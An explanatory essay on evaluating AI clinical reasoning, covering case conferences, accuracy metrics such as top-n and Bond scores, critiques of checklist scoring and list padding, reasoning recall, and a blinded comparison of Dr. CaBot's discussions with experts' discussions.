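# Evaluating open-ended clinical reasoning beyond diagnostic accuracy: justification, citations and learner engagement

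## What an expert does in a clinical case discussion

A clinical case discussion is a teaching exercise in which a physician reasons towards an explanation of a patient's illness, either in front of an audience or in writing. It starts with the case presentation, which gives the patient's account of the illness, the examination findings and the first test results. The physician uses these to build a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings, and argues for the ranking. The exercise ends with the final diagnosis, which is established by a definitive test such as a biopsy or an autopsy.

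Physicians have taught with clinical case discussions for more than a century, and since the 1950s researchers have used the same cases to test diagnostic computer programs. Most of those tests compared the program's diagnosis with the final diagnosis. That comparison covers only one line of a discussion that may run to several pages, which learners read for the argument.

### One case, step by step

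In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman comes to hospital after three weeks of fever and ten days of increasing breathlessness. She has a dry cough. A month ago she flew home from a long holiday. Her family doctor gave her a week of antibiotics, and the fever went away, then came back. Her temperature is 38.6°C. The admitting doctor hears a previously unrecorded heart murmur and crackles at the base of both lungs, sees thin dark lines under two fingernails, and finds no swelling in her legs. Her white cell count is high, her urine contains a trace of blood, and a chest X-ray shows hazy shadows low in both lungs.

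The expert first summarises the case in one sentence: an older woman with three weeks of relapsing fever, a new murmur and worsening breathlessness. Physicians call this summary a problem representation. It involves judgement, since the expert has left out the flight and given the murmur more prominence. Somebody who summarised the case as "fever, cough and an abnormal chest X-ray" would be working on a different problem.

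The expert next proposes candidate diseases. Fever and breathlessness together narrow the list very little. *Facilitating the transition from physiology to hospital wards* describes a teaching conference in which students discussed a patient with the same two complaints. The patient's productive cough and pain on breathing pointed to the lungs, but the group also had to consider heart conditions such as heart failure and endocarditis, an infection of the heart's valves or inner lining. Experienced physicians do much of this by recognition. Rodman explains in *Can AI Make Medicine More Human?* (2024) that they store what they know in groupings called scripts. Sudden breathlessness brings to mind a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lungs) or a massive heart attack, while breathlessness that worsens slowly brings to mind a quite different list. For the invented patient, the expert proposes pneumonia,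 infective endocarditis and pulmonary embolism, then weighs the findings for and against each.

| Diagnosis | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Fever, cough, high white cell count, shadows on the X-ray | Fever returned after antibiotics; murmur and blood in the urine unexplained |
| Infective endocarditis | Relapsing fever, new murmur, dark lines under the nails, blood in the urine; a leaking valve would also explain the breathlessness and the shadows | No known valve disease; no blood culture yet |
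| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness, recent long flight | Three weeks of fever; no leg swelling; murmur unexplained |

How much a finding counts depends on the other possible diagnoses. The X-ray shadows fit pneumonia well, but fluid backing up behind a leaking valve can look much the same. The X-ray therefore does little to distinguish the diagnoses in the first two rows, and the murmur distinguishes them much better.

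The expert then commits to endocarditis as the leading diagnosis, meaning it is likely enough to act on before anyone is certain. When listing possible diagnoses, an internist usually puts the most likely one first, whereas an emergency physician often starts with the most dangerous, and might put pulmonary embolism at the top without thinking it is the best explanation.

Finally, the expert asks for several blood cultures, taken before any more antibiotics are given, and an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart). The earlier antibiotics could make the cultures falsely negative, so a negative result would not rule out endocarditis. In the invented case, the scan shows infected material on the mitral valve and the cultures grow a streptococcus, so the final diagnosis is infective endocarditis.

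*Veno-venous extracorporeal membrane oxygenation support for severe leptospirosis* reports the case of a 58-year-old farmer with three days of high fever and rapidly worsening breathlessness. The doctors first diagnosed severe pneumonia, but the farmer had leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people can catch from contaminated water and soil. The history mentioned recent farm work with possible exposure to both, a detail that could have changed the order of likely diagnoses.

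These steps follow the order in which an expert explains a case, which may differ from the order in which the expert thought it through. A cardiologist might suspect endocarditis within seconds of hearing about the fever and the murmur, and work out the argument against pneumonia afterwards. A written discussion is therefore good evidence of what its author can defend, but weaker evidence of how the author reached the diagnosis.

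### The clinicopathological conference

The best-known setting for this exercise is the clinicopathological conference (CPC), in which an expert reasons from the case presentation before hearing the confirmed diagnosis. It grew out of a complaint by Walter B. Cannon, a student at Harvard Medical School in 1898, who found his four-hour lectures "dreary and benumbing" and wanted medical students to learn from real cases, as his roommate did at the law school. Richard Cabot, an internist at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, took up the idea for students and then extended it to qualified doctors, as the Russell Museum's *Shop talk heard ’round the World* (2025) recounts. In 1910 Cabot and the hospital's pathologist, James Homer Wright, began to present the cases of patients who had died. Each Thursday at noon a physician worked through a patient's history on stage while the audience asked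 questions about the method. The physician offered a diagnosis, and the audience then heard the autopsy findings.

Cabot was particularly interested in error. A study of 3,000 autopsies led him to publish a list of what he called "classic" mistakes in diagnosis in 1912, according to *The Case of Richard Cabot* (1990), a short biography in a textbook edited by Walker, Hall and Hurst. He was also willing to use himself as an example. When a student at one conference asked whether he had considered rheumatic pneumonia, he answered, "That's a good idea; I never thought of it," according to the medical magazine Proto (2022). The autopsy proved the student right. The historian Christopher Crenner, a biographer of Cabot, told Proto (2011) that the conference was "a dramatic event" because physicians risked being wrong in public. Physicians still take that risk. In 1978 *The New England Journal of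 Medicine* printed a misdiagnosis by its editor, Arnold Relman.

Cabot began mailing the cases in 1915, sending four a week to about 800 subscribers who paid $5 a year. The *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal*, which became *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1928, then took them over as the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital. Some accounts date the series from 1924, but *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection whose first case appeared on 25 October 1923, and counts 7,102 cases up to February 2025.

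The modern conference keeps most of Cabot's design. The patient's doctors present the case. The discussant, an expert who took no part in the patient's care, explains to a room of colleagues how the possible diagnoses compare and which is most likely, and the doctors then reveal the answer, as Caruso describes in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*. Discussants also say which test they would use to confirm their view. Afterwards they write up the talk, and the journal prints it with the case.

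The discussant therefore argues without knowing the answer, before an audience that can judge the argument. Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records* quotes a view from 1960 by Benjamin Castleman, who co-edited a collection of the conferences. Castleman thought that naming the right disease mattered less than giving the audience "a logical and instructive analysis" of the diseases relevant to the case. In his view, a wrong answer did not matter if the right one was almost unattainable and the discussant dealt well with the practical problems. By that standard, counting correct diagnoses measures the less important part of the discussant's performance.

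By 2002, imaging and laboratory medicine had improved so much that fewer patients baffled their doctors, and the series' editor, Nancy Lee Harris, added cases about treatment. The discussant knows the diagnosis from the start in these cases, so they cannot be used to test diagnosis. Most cases still can be. Buckley and colleagues found a differential diagnosis section in 377 of the 409 cases published between January 2015 and February 2025.

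### How the cases became a test for computers

Conference cases appeal to programmers because they are hard, come as text, have a confirmed answer, and have already been attempted by an expert under the same conditions. Rodman writes that Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted worked through hundreds of the published cases in the 1950s and proposed a system in which patients would record their histories on punch cards and a computer would print the possible diagnoses in order of probability, revising them as test results came in. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, credit Ledley and Lusted's 1959 paper in *Science*, *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis*, with making complex diagnostic cases the standard test for medical computing systems, and they have remained so since.

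The most instructive early trial tested INTERNIST-1, a University of Pittsburgh program that covered most of internal medicine. The program used arithmetic to apply roughly the same reasoning as the table above. Each candidate disease gained points for the findings it explained. It lost points for findings it usually causes but the patient lacked, and lost more for findings it didn't explain. A finding that occurs in only one disease earned that disease 80 points. The program declared a diagnosis once the highest-scoring disease was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. Competitors were, roughly, diseases that would explain the same findings.

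In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested the program on conference cases from 1969. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base, which made the test easier for the program than a random sample. Those 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 correctly identified 25, the hospital's own clinicians 28 and the discussants 35. But the discussants were no more cautious than the others. They also named 13 diseases that the patients did not have, compared with 11 for the program.

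The program's most common error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause, which it did six times. In one case it attributed the patient's low potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure. Low potassium helps bring on encephalopathy, so the program had the causation backwards and stopped looking for what had lowered the potassium. A count of correct diagnoses can miss this kind of error, but a physician reading the explanation would have a fair chance of catching it.

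Miller and colleagues chose the conferences because they were challenging and detailed enough for a computer to analyse, but warned in the same paper against using such cases to validate a program for clinical work. The warning still applies, because the cases are very different from those doctors see on an ordinary day in a hospital. The editor and five deputies meet weekly to choose one, and every case has to teach something. Many have been what physicians call zebras, rare conditions that few doctors will ever see. The cases are also arranged before they reach the discussant, although Cabot himself had cautioned that "cases do not often come to us systematically arranged" like a textbook account of typhoid.

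The way a case is arranged gives away information. When the invented presentation mentions that the woman's legs are not swollen, the reader can infer that a doctor thought of a clot and looked for one. To measure how much such details help, Buckley and colleagues removed the explicitly normal findings from the cases and asked several language models for a diagnosis again. The share of cases in which the models ranked the right disease first fell by about 4 to 5%. This effect is modest, but it reflects only one kind of help. The discussant, human or machine, also never has to decide which questions to ask or pick the relevant facts out of a disorderly chart. Buckley and colleagues conclude that careless use of the conferences can overstate how well an AI system would do in real diagnosis.

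### What a discussion contains besides the diagnosis

INTERNIST-1 produced diagnoses and scores, whereas a large language model can write the whole discussion. Such a model is trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions and work through problems. Given a case presentation and a request for a differential diagnosis, it writes the differential a piece at a time, with each piece depending on the case and on what it has already written. Developers can also give it example discussions to imitate and a tool for searching the medical literature, as Buckley and colleagues did for their AI discussant, Dr. CaBot.

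Text made in this way can have the form of an expert's argument even if the argument is unsound, so its three parts other than the diagnosis need to be checked separately from it.

The justification is the findings and arguments stated for and against each diagnosis considered. In the invented case, it is the table's contents and the reason the murmur should count for more than the X-ray.

The citations are the published sources that the discussant attaches to particular claims. Citation support means that a source backs the specific claim it is attached to. For example, if the discussant cites a paper for the statement that earlier antibiotics can turn blood cultures negative, the paper may exist but not support that statement.

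Learner engagement is a rater's judgement of how well the discussion would hold a learner's attention and involve them. It does not measure learning. A physician can find the endocarditis discussion engaging and score it highly without anyone testing whether a student could recognise another case of endocarditis.

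## What a diagnostic accuracy score records and what it leaves out

The quickest way to score the endocarditis discussion is to check whether it names endocarditis. Medical AI is still tested mainly for accuracy on multiple-choice and short-answer questions, according to *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the plan for a study that will score the reasoning instead. Because each case has a confirmed answer, an accuracy score depends less on a rater's judgment, and researchers can test each new model on hundreds of cases.

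### Counting hits

The basic measure is top-n accuracy, where n is the number of places on the list that count. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, treat a differential as correct if any of its first n diagnoses is correct, then work out the share of cases that pass:

top-n accuracy = cases with the correct diagnosis among the first n ÷ all cases

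Top-1 accuracy counts a case as correct only if the right diagnosis is first on the list. Top-10 accuracy counts a right diagnosis in tenth place the same as one in first, so it can never be lower than top-1. McDuff and colleagues tested AMIE, a Google language model tuned for diagnosis, on 302 conference cases. The correct disease was first on AMIE's list in 29% of cases and among the first ten in 59%. For twenty internists working without reference material, the figures were 16% and 34%.

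Marking each diagnosis as right or wrong gives no credit for near misses. The Bond score was designed to give partial credit. Bond, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) devised it in *Differential Diagnosis Generators* to compare four diagnosis programs on 20 test cases. The two best programs averaged 3.45 out of 5. Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) applied the scale to GPT-4's lists for 70 conference cases in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* and gave an example of each score.

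| Bond score | What the list contains | Final diagnosis in the example | GPT-4's leading diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis | Encephalitis due to Behçet's disease | Neuro-Behçet's disease |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact | Listeria infection of the heart muscle | Lyme carditis |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | *Erysipelothrix* infection | Streptococcal skin infection |
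| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help | Inflammation from amyloid in the brain's blood vessels | Autoimmune encephalitis |
| 0 | Nothing close | A rare form of dermatomyositis | Coccidioidomycosis, a fungal infection |

This version has no score of 1 and gives the bottom step a 0, whereas McDuff and colleagues gave it a 1, so averages from the two studies are not quite comparable. An answer rated "very close" can also lead to the wrong treatment. Lyme carditis and a listeria infection of the heart are both bacterial, but ceftriaxone, a standard drug for Lyme carditis, does not work against listeria.

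Each step of the scale describes the best item on the list, so the score doesn't depend on the other items, their order or the reasons for including them.

### Two answers to one case

Suppose two discussants write up the invented case of the 61-year-old woman with relapsing fever and a new murmur. One ranks infective endocarditis first, then pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, and explains why the murmur and the blood in the urine favour endocarditis. The other lists ten diseases without comment: pneumonia, tuberculosis, pulmonary embolism, lymphoma, malaria, lupus, infective endocarditis, sarcoidosis, heart failure and a reaction to the antibiotics.

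| Measure | Focused list of three | Unfocused list of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | Hit | Miss |
| Top-10 accuracy | Hit | Hit |
| Bond score | 5 | 5 |

The two lists have the same top-10 accuracy and Bond score. They differ on top-1 accuracy only because the second list doesn't put endocarditis first. If the second discussant moved it to the top and changed nothing else, the lists would tie on all three measures, but a doctor who had to act on the second list would still have little idea where to start.

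Some researchers have measured padding using precision, the share of listed diseases that are appropriate. Recall is the share of all appropriate diseases that are listed. If a specialist thought five of the ten diseases above were appropriate, the unfocused list would have a precision of 50%. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a review of older programs, describes a comparison of four of them in which experts considered only 21% to 46% of the suggested diagnoses appropriate. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* used precision as well as recall, along with doctors' ratings of each whole list from poor to excellent, because a useful differential has to leave out irrelevant diseases.

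McDuff and colleagues also checked whether the lists were appropriate. For each case, a specialist wrote a differential and rated the other lists against it. AMIE's lists averaged 4.34 out of 5 and the unassisted internists' lists 3.74, which suggests that AMIE was not finding the right answer by padding its lists with inappropriate diagnoses.

Additive checklists extend hit counting to longer answers. Experts list the items a good answer might include and assign each one a point or two, and a rater adds up the points for the items that appear. A checklist for the invented case might give one point each for blood cultures, an echocardiogram, an electrocardiogram, kidney function tests, urine microscopy and a repeat chest X-ray. A discussant who asked only for the cultures and the echocardiogram would score 2 out of 6. Someone who ordered all six tests plus a bone marrow biopsy and a whole-body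 scan would score 6 out of 6, because the checklist doesn't deduct points for extra tests.

### What o1-preview scored

The most quoted recent results come from these kinds of score. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 30 April 2026) reports six experiments, most of them on o1-preview. OpenAI released that model in September 2024, more than a year and a half before the article appeared, and the article notes that newer models had replaced it.

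In the conference experiment, o1-preview wrote a differential for each of 143 cases published between 2021 and September 2024, and two physicians gave the lists Bond scores. The model's measured accuracy depends on which answers count as correct. The correct diagnosis was first on the list in 52% of cases and somewhere on the list in 78.3%. The list included a diagnosis that was correct, very close or potentially helpful in 97.9% of cases.

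In about a quarter of the cases, o1-preview listed the right disease but put another one first. One example, from an earlier version of the paper, is the *Erysipelothrix* case, on which GPT-4 had scored 3. Here o1-preview named cutaneous anthrax as the most likely diagnosis, with tularaemia second and *Erysipelothrix* third, and Brodeur and colleagues gave the list a 5. That score is correct under the scale's rules, but a reader of the discussion would have concluded that the patient probably had anthrax.

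Because the cases are published, o1-preview's training data might have included some of them. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of cases published before its training cutoff and 73.5% of those published after. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the later group had only about 34 cases, so the comparison could also have missed a moderate effect of memorization.

Another experiment used the Grey Matters cases, five descriptions based on real patients, each followed by questions about management, or what to do next. Two physicians marked o1-preview's answers with an additive checklist, and its median score was 89%. In an earlier trial on the same cases, the median was 34% for physicians using conventional resources such as internet searches and medical reference sites, 41% for physicians who could also use GPT-4, and 42% for GPT-4 alone.

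Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), who ran the earlier trial, explain in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail, that a higher score means a more comprehensive answer, and that no clear threshold marks good care. For each case, they convened two generalists, two specialists and a member of the research team, and gave points for every answer the group thought reasonable. The gap between 89% and 34% therefore reflects a difference in how much of a deliberately exhaustive list the answers covered, and the lower score does not mean that the physicians got two thirds of their decisions wrong.

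### Whether length explains the gap

Allen Li made a stronger version of this criticism in a letter to *Science*, reprinted in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. Li points out that the instructions for the conference cases set no limit on the length of the differential, and that most of the Grey Matters checklist adds points but never subtracts them. One question, about a patient with unexplained weight loss, spreads 19 points over 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford enough food. Li acknowledges that one question, on antibiotics, is an exception because it gives no points for clinically wrong choices.

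Li gives an example from the conference cases, where o1-preview also had to say which tests it would order next. For a patient with Crohn's disease, it proposed more than 30 tests and four specialist consultations, and the raters still marked the plan "helpful", the middle rating on a three-step scale. Li also objects to a bone marrow biopsy in the plan, which is a little unfair because the model suggested it only if other findings pointed to leukaemia. But Li's criticism of the scale is sound, because no number of unnecessary tests would have lowered the plan's rating below "helpful".

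Li is right about how the scoring works. Several results suggest that it explains only part of the AI's lead over physicians, though this is less certain.

GPT-4 scored 42% on the Grey Matters cases, only eight points more than the physicians. Chatbots tend to write at length, so if length alone earned points, GPT-4 should have done far better. o1-preview may write even longer answers, but the *Science* article doesn't compare answers of equal length, so readers can't tell how many of o1-preview's extra points came from better judgement. In the trial of physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They may have had better advice, or they may simply have written down more.

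The evidence is clearer for the conference cases. Li notes that o1-preview had a top-1 accuracy of 66.3% and a top-10 accuracy of 81.2% on 101 of them, and attributes the difference to the model listing many possible diagnoses. Physicians also gain from a longer list. The internists in the AMIE study had a top-1 accuracy of 16% and a top-10 accuracy of 34%. Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview also beat a physician baseline on those 101 cases in top-1 accuracy, which a longer list does not improve.

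McDuff and colleagues tested the effect of list length. The internists typically gave six diagnoses, while AMIE gave ten. When the researchers counted only as many of AMIE's diagnoses as the physician had offered for the same case, its accuracy stayed at about 59%. AMIE's correct answers were mostly near the top of its lists, so the extra entries added almost nothing to its score. This result is for a different and older model, but it shows that a long list does not always inflate a score and that researchers can check whether it has.

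Li regards the emergency department experiment as the best in the *Science* article. It compared o1, the full version of the model, with two physicians on 76 real patients at three stages of care. Each list could include up to five diagnoses. At the first stage, when a nurse had taken only basic details, o1's list included an exact or very close diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. By admission to hospital, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%. A diagnosis counted wherever it appeared on the list, although Li describes these as cases in which the correct diagnosis was "at the top".

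The model's lead did shrink as more information became available. Li reasonably points out that the lead was largest when there was least information, and that doctors rarely have to commit to a diagnosis at that stage. Li also suggests that rewarding long lists of diagnoses helps the AI most when information is sparse. That explanation is much weaker here than for the Grey Matters cases, because answers were limited to five diagnoses.

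Two of Li's examples don't support the wider pattern Li sees across the six experiments, in which the AI's lead is small or absent wherever the score measures focused judgement. The first used six older diagnostic cases that have never been released to the public. o1-preview had a median score of 97%, and physicians with conventional resources had 74%. The estimated lead was 20.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9), which is very imprecise because there were so few cases, but not small. The second counted how many dangerous, "cannot-miss" diagnoses each list included. A longer list should help there too, so if enumeration were driving the results, o1-preview should have won easily, but it did not do significantly better than the physicians.

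Li's remaining objection, that five of the six experiments compared new AI answers with results from earlier studies, is correct and important. In the Grey Matters experiment, the physicians and o1-preview were given the same cases and scored with the same checklist, although the summary Li posted with the letter says the cases were different. But different people marked the two sets of answers, and those who marked o1-preview's saw no physicians' answers among them, so they knew they were grading a machine. A lenient marker could add several points to o1-preview's score as a result, but would be very unlikely to add 55.

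Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their cases were tidy and came mostly from internal and emergency medicine, and that o1-preview did not always improve on earlier models. They do not list the checklist's additive scoring or the use of historical comparisons as limitations.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Even a short list with the right disease at the top may rest on a bad argument. A discussant could arrive at endocarditis in the invented case by claiming that the air in aircraft cabins infects heart valves. The argument is nonsense, but the list would still count as correct on top-1 accuracy and get a Bond score of 5.

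Language models sometimes reach the correct diagnosis through incorrect reasoning. In a 2024 study of GPT-4's interpretation of medical images, the model did so in up to a third of cases. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), who cite that study in *MedCaseReasoning*, set out to measure the problem on a larger scale by comparing models' reasoning with what clinicians had written.

Language models screened 98,994 published case reports for those in which clinicians weighed several diagnoses, then split each selected report into a case presentation, a list of the clinicians' reasons and a final diagnosis. This produced 14,489 cases, of which 897 formed the test set. Four physicians checked a sample of 100 cases and found the extracted reasoning faithful and relevant in 93% of them.

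Wu and colleagues then calculated what they call reasoning recall, which is the fraction of the clinicians' reasons for a case that also appear in the model's written reasoning. The final score is the average over all cases.

One example is a patient with psychosis who had received a liver transplant for Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The clinicians ruled out a return of Wilson's disease because they found no excess copper. They ruled out the anti-rejection drug as the cause because its level had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the level fell. They also found no sign of drug misuse or another illness, and diagnosed schizophrenia. The answer from a small model in Meta's Llama family covered only the copper and attributed the psychosis to the transplant, so it scored one out of three.

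DeepSeek R1 had the highest reasoning recall, giving 64.2% of the clinicians' reasons. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, but Wu and colleagues could not score its reasoning recall because OpenAI doesn't release its full reasoning. After further training on clinicians' reasoning, the small Llama model nearly matched R1's accuracy (47.9% against 48.0%) but gave only 48.5% of the clinicians' reasons, a difference that accuracy alone would not have shown.

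Those accuracy figures count a case as correct if any of a model's ten attempts was right. o3 was right in 64.5% of cases with ten attempts but 47.0% with one, so repeated guessing raises a score much as a longer list can.

Reasoning recall has a related weakness, because it does not penalise false or irrelevant reasons. Models that wrote more tended to score higher (correlation 0.79). A model can also lose marks for a sound argument that the clinicians did not write down. A recall of 64.2% therefore does not mean that 64.2% of R1's reasoning was good. The measure is better at exposing omissions. In one case, a model diagnosed Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, without considering that the rash was salmon-coloured and worsened when the fever rose. The clinicians thought those details pointed to adult-onset Still's disease, an inflammatory condition. R1 and o3 are both from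 the first half of 2025, and newer models may well leave out less.

### Strong diagnoses, weak differentials

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) scored each stage of a case separately. They gave 21 language models 29 teaching cases from the *MSD Manual*, a medical reference work. Each case unfolded in steps, with questions about the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Medical students matched the models' answers to the manual's multiple-choice options.

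The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential. On differential questions, many models failed more than 80% of the time to give a fully correct answer. Much of the contrast with o1-preview's 78.3% on the conference cases comes from the scoring. Rao and colleagues gave full credit only to an answer that included every correct option and no incorrect ones. Under that rule, the unfocused list of ten fails, and the focused list of three would also fail if the answer key contained a fourth disease.

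All-or-nothing marking lowers scores on questions with many options. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. When Rao and colleagues analysed the proportion correct instead, models still scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions, and the gap appeared in nearly every model.

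Rao and colleagues think the models settle on a single answer too early, where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. Their results are consistent with that, but the order of the questions could explain them more simply. The models answered the differential questions early in each case and gave the final diagnosis later, when they had more information. The physicians in the emergency department also did better as they got more information.

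The study also introduced a summary score, PrIME-LLM, meant to favour models that do well at every stage. It plots a model's accuracy in five areas on a five-sided chart and measures the area of the resulting shape as a share of the largest possible one. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the chart, this works out as:

PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

A model with 80% accuracy in every area gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.64. The models' PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while their accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90, and Rao and colleagues argue that the new score therefore distinguishes models better than plain accuracy does. But multiplying accuracies together automatically spreads them out, and the two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The separate results for each stage are more informative than either total.

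The newest models in the study, including Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, came out in late 2025. Rao and colleagues left the optional reasoning settings off, so their figures probably understate what even those models could do. The team also did not test any physicians on the same questions, so the results cannot show whether doctors would have written better differentials under the same strict marking.

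## A blinded comparison of AI and expert case discussions

The physicians who graded o1-preview's answers to the Grey Matters cases knew that an AI had written them. The Dr. CaBot study used blinding, which means hiding the source of a text from raters, to keep their opinions of AI out of the scores. Buckley and colleagues gave physicians two discussions of the same published conference case, one by the expert discussant and one by their AI discussant, Dr. CaBot, without saying which was which. The physicians guessed whether a person or an AI had written each discussion and rated its quality.

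Buckley and colleagues have revised the paper since it first appeared in September 2025. The revised version includes a test on 72 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network of the US National Institutes of Health. CaBot identified the working diagnosis for 50 of them (69%) from referral notes alone. This is another measure of accuracy, while the blinded ratings are more unusual because they cover the whole written discussion.

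### How Dr. CaBot writes

CaBot is built on OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model in Wu and colleagues' study. Buckley and colleagues added two kinds of search.

CaBot finds old cases that resemble the new one. The team turned the case presentations of more than 6,000 conferences into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. CaBot does the same with the new case, then picks the two closest matches from a decade that the user chooses. It gives o3 the experts' discussions of those two cases and instructs it to imitate their style.

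The other search covers about 1.6 million research abstracts. While preparing a discussion, o3 can search them up to 25 times and use the results of one search to decide what to look for next. According to Caruso, the abstracts come from high-impact journals, and the search helps CaBot cite its sources properly and avoid making up facts.

For the invented patient with relapsing fever and a new murmur, the first search might return one old case of endocarditis and one of fever after travel. These cases would give o3 examples of how an expert opens a discussion, how much space each disease gets and where the references go. It might then search for how often antibiotics turn blood cultures negative and how often endocarditis causes dark lines under the nails, before writing several pages of continuous prose.

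Buckley and colleagues also tuned their prompts so that the text would match the format of a published discussion. Blinding would have failed otherwise, because readers would easily recognize a typical chatbot answer by its bullet points and bold headings. But CaBot then resembles an expert discussant partly because its developers designed it to, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the system reasons like one.

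The two old discussions give o3 arguments to borrow as well as a style. An expert who discussed a similar patient has already worked out how to tell endocarditis from pneumonia, and o3 can reuse that reasoning. A rater who admires how CaBot weighs the murmur against the X-ray may be admiring an earlier discussant's work. Human experts learn from old cases too, so this isn't cheating, but it makes the ratings harder to interpret as a measure of o3's own reasoning.

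The imitation probably affects CaBot's writing much more than its diagnoses. Buckley and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, solved 44% of the conference cases and that o3 solved 84% with no extra medical training. They credit the improvement to larger models and more reasoning when answering, and think elaborate prompts now add little. Those results concern diagnosis, though, and the prompts could make a large difference when physicians rate the writing.

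### What the physicians did

Five internists took part: two fully qualified attendings and three residents still training in their specialty. All five guessed whether the discussions came from AI or an expert, and four physicians rated the quality of the discussions.

| | Guessing the source | Rating the quality |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 5 | 4 |
| Pairs of discussions | 31 | 22 |
| Individual texts | 62 | 44 |
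| Task | Say whether a person or an AI wrote it | Score it from 1 to 5 on four qualities |
| Result | 16 guesses right (26%) | CaBot ahead on all four |

The four qualities were overall quality, diagnostic justification, citation quality and learner engagement. A score on a short ordered scale like this is called a Likert rating. With 44 texts and four qualities, the comparison uses at most 176 scores.

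A careful reader can judge some of these qualities from the text alone. If a discussion of the invented case never explains why the murmur should count for more than the X-ray, a physician can see that and mark down the justification. Citations are harder to judge. A reader can see whether the references are recent, come from respected journals and sit next to claims that need them, but has to open a paper to find out whether it supports the claim. Physicians can score citation quality without doing this, and can rate a discussion highly overall without checking its facts. When the journal printed one of CaBot's discussions in October 2025, it included a warning from the editor, quoted by Caruso, that the discussion "has not been analyzed for correctness".

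The best feature of the design is that each rater compared the expert's and CaBot's discussions of the same case. Conference cases vary widely in difficulty and interest, and a dull case can make any discussion look dull, but the pairing largely cancels out these differences. It also means that a lenient rater would raise the expert's scores along with CaBot's.

### Guesses below chance

The physicians were right in 16 of 62 guesses (26%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). They would be expected to guess right about half the time if the two kinds of text were impossible to tell apart. Buckley and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to distinguish CaBot's discussions from an expert's.

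The physicians misidentified the source about 74% of the time. Guessing would have produced errors only about half the time, so they were picking up on a real difference between the texts. They could often tell the texts apart, but tended to take the AI for the human and the human for the AI.

Their written comments suggest one reason. A physician described an expert's discussion as "crazy verbose and really hard to follow" and would have been shocked to learn that a doctor had written it. This rater evidently expected a machine to be more long-winded and less clear than a doctor. That was reasonable given the chatbots of the time, but CaBot had instructions to write like a journal contributor.

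The confidence interval is too narrow because it treats the 62 guesses as independent. A physician who decides that one text in a pair is by an AI will normally conclude that the other is by a person, in which case both guesses are right or both are wrong. If every pair worked like that, 16 right guesses out of 62 would amount to 8 right pairs out of 31. The percentage would be the same, but the same formula would give an interval from 14% to 43%.

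Random guessing would get 8 or fewer of the 31 pairs right, or 23 or more, about once in 90 tries. If the 62 guesses were independent, a result as extreme as 16 correct guesses would occur by chance about once in 6,000 tries. The physicians' guesses therefore still look worse than chance after allowing for the pairing, but the evidence is much weaker than the published interval implies. One case marked "unsure" barely affects these figures.

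Apart from the pairing, the guesses are linked because each physician judged several pairs and probably used the same rule of thumb for all of them. Suppose the five had split the pairs about equally, and three of them had always picked the wordier text as the AI's and always been wrong. If the other two had guessed at random, the group would have got six or seven pairs right, close to the eight implied by the real result. The below-chance score could therefore come from a misconception shared by three people. A different five physicians might have done much better, particularly if they had read more AI-generated text.

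### How wrong guesses can affect the ratings

The physicians' poor guesses about who had written each discussion don't prove that the blinding kept prejudice for or against AI from affecting their scores. A physician who wrongly believed that AI had written a discussion could still have scored it according to that belief.

A rater's prejudice depends on who the rater thinks wrote the text, so ideal blinding leaves raters with no idea. These raters had an opinion about who wrote almost every text, and they were usually wrong. If they disliked AI writing, they would have marked down the discussion they thought was the AI's, which in most pairs was the human expert's.

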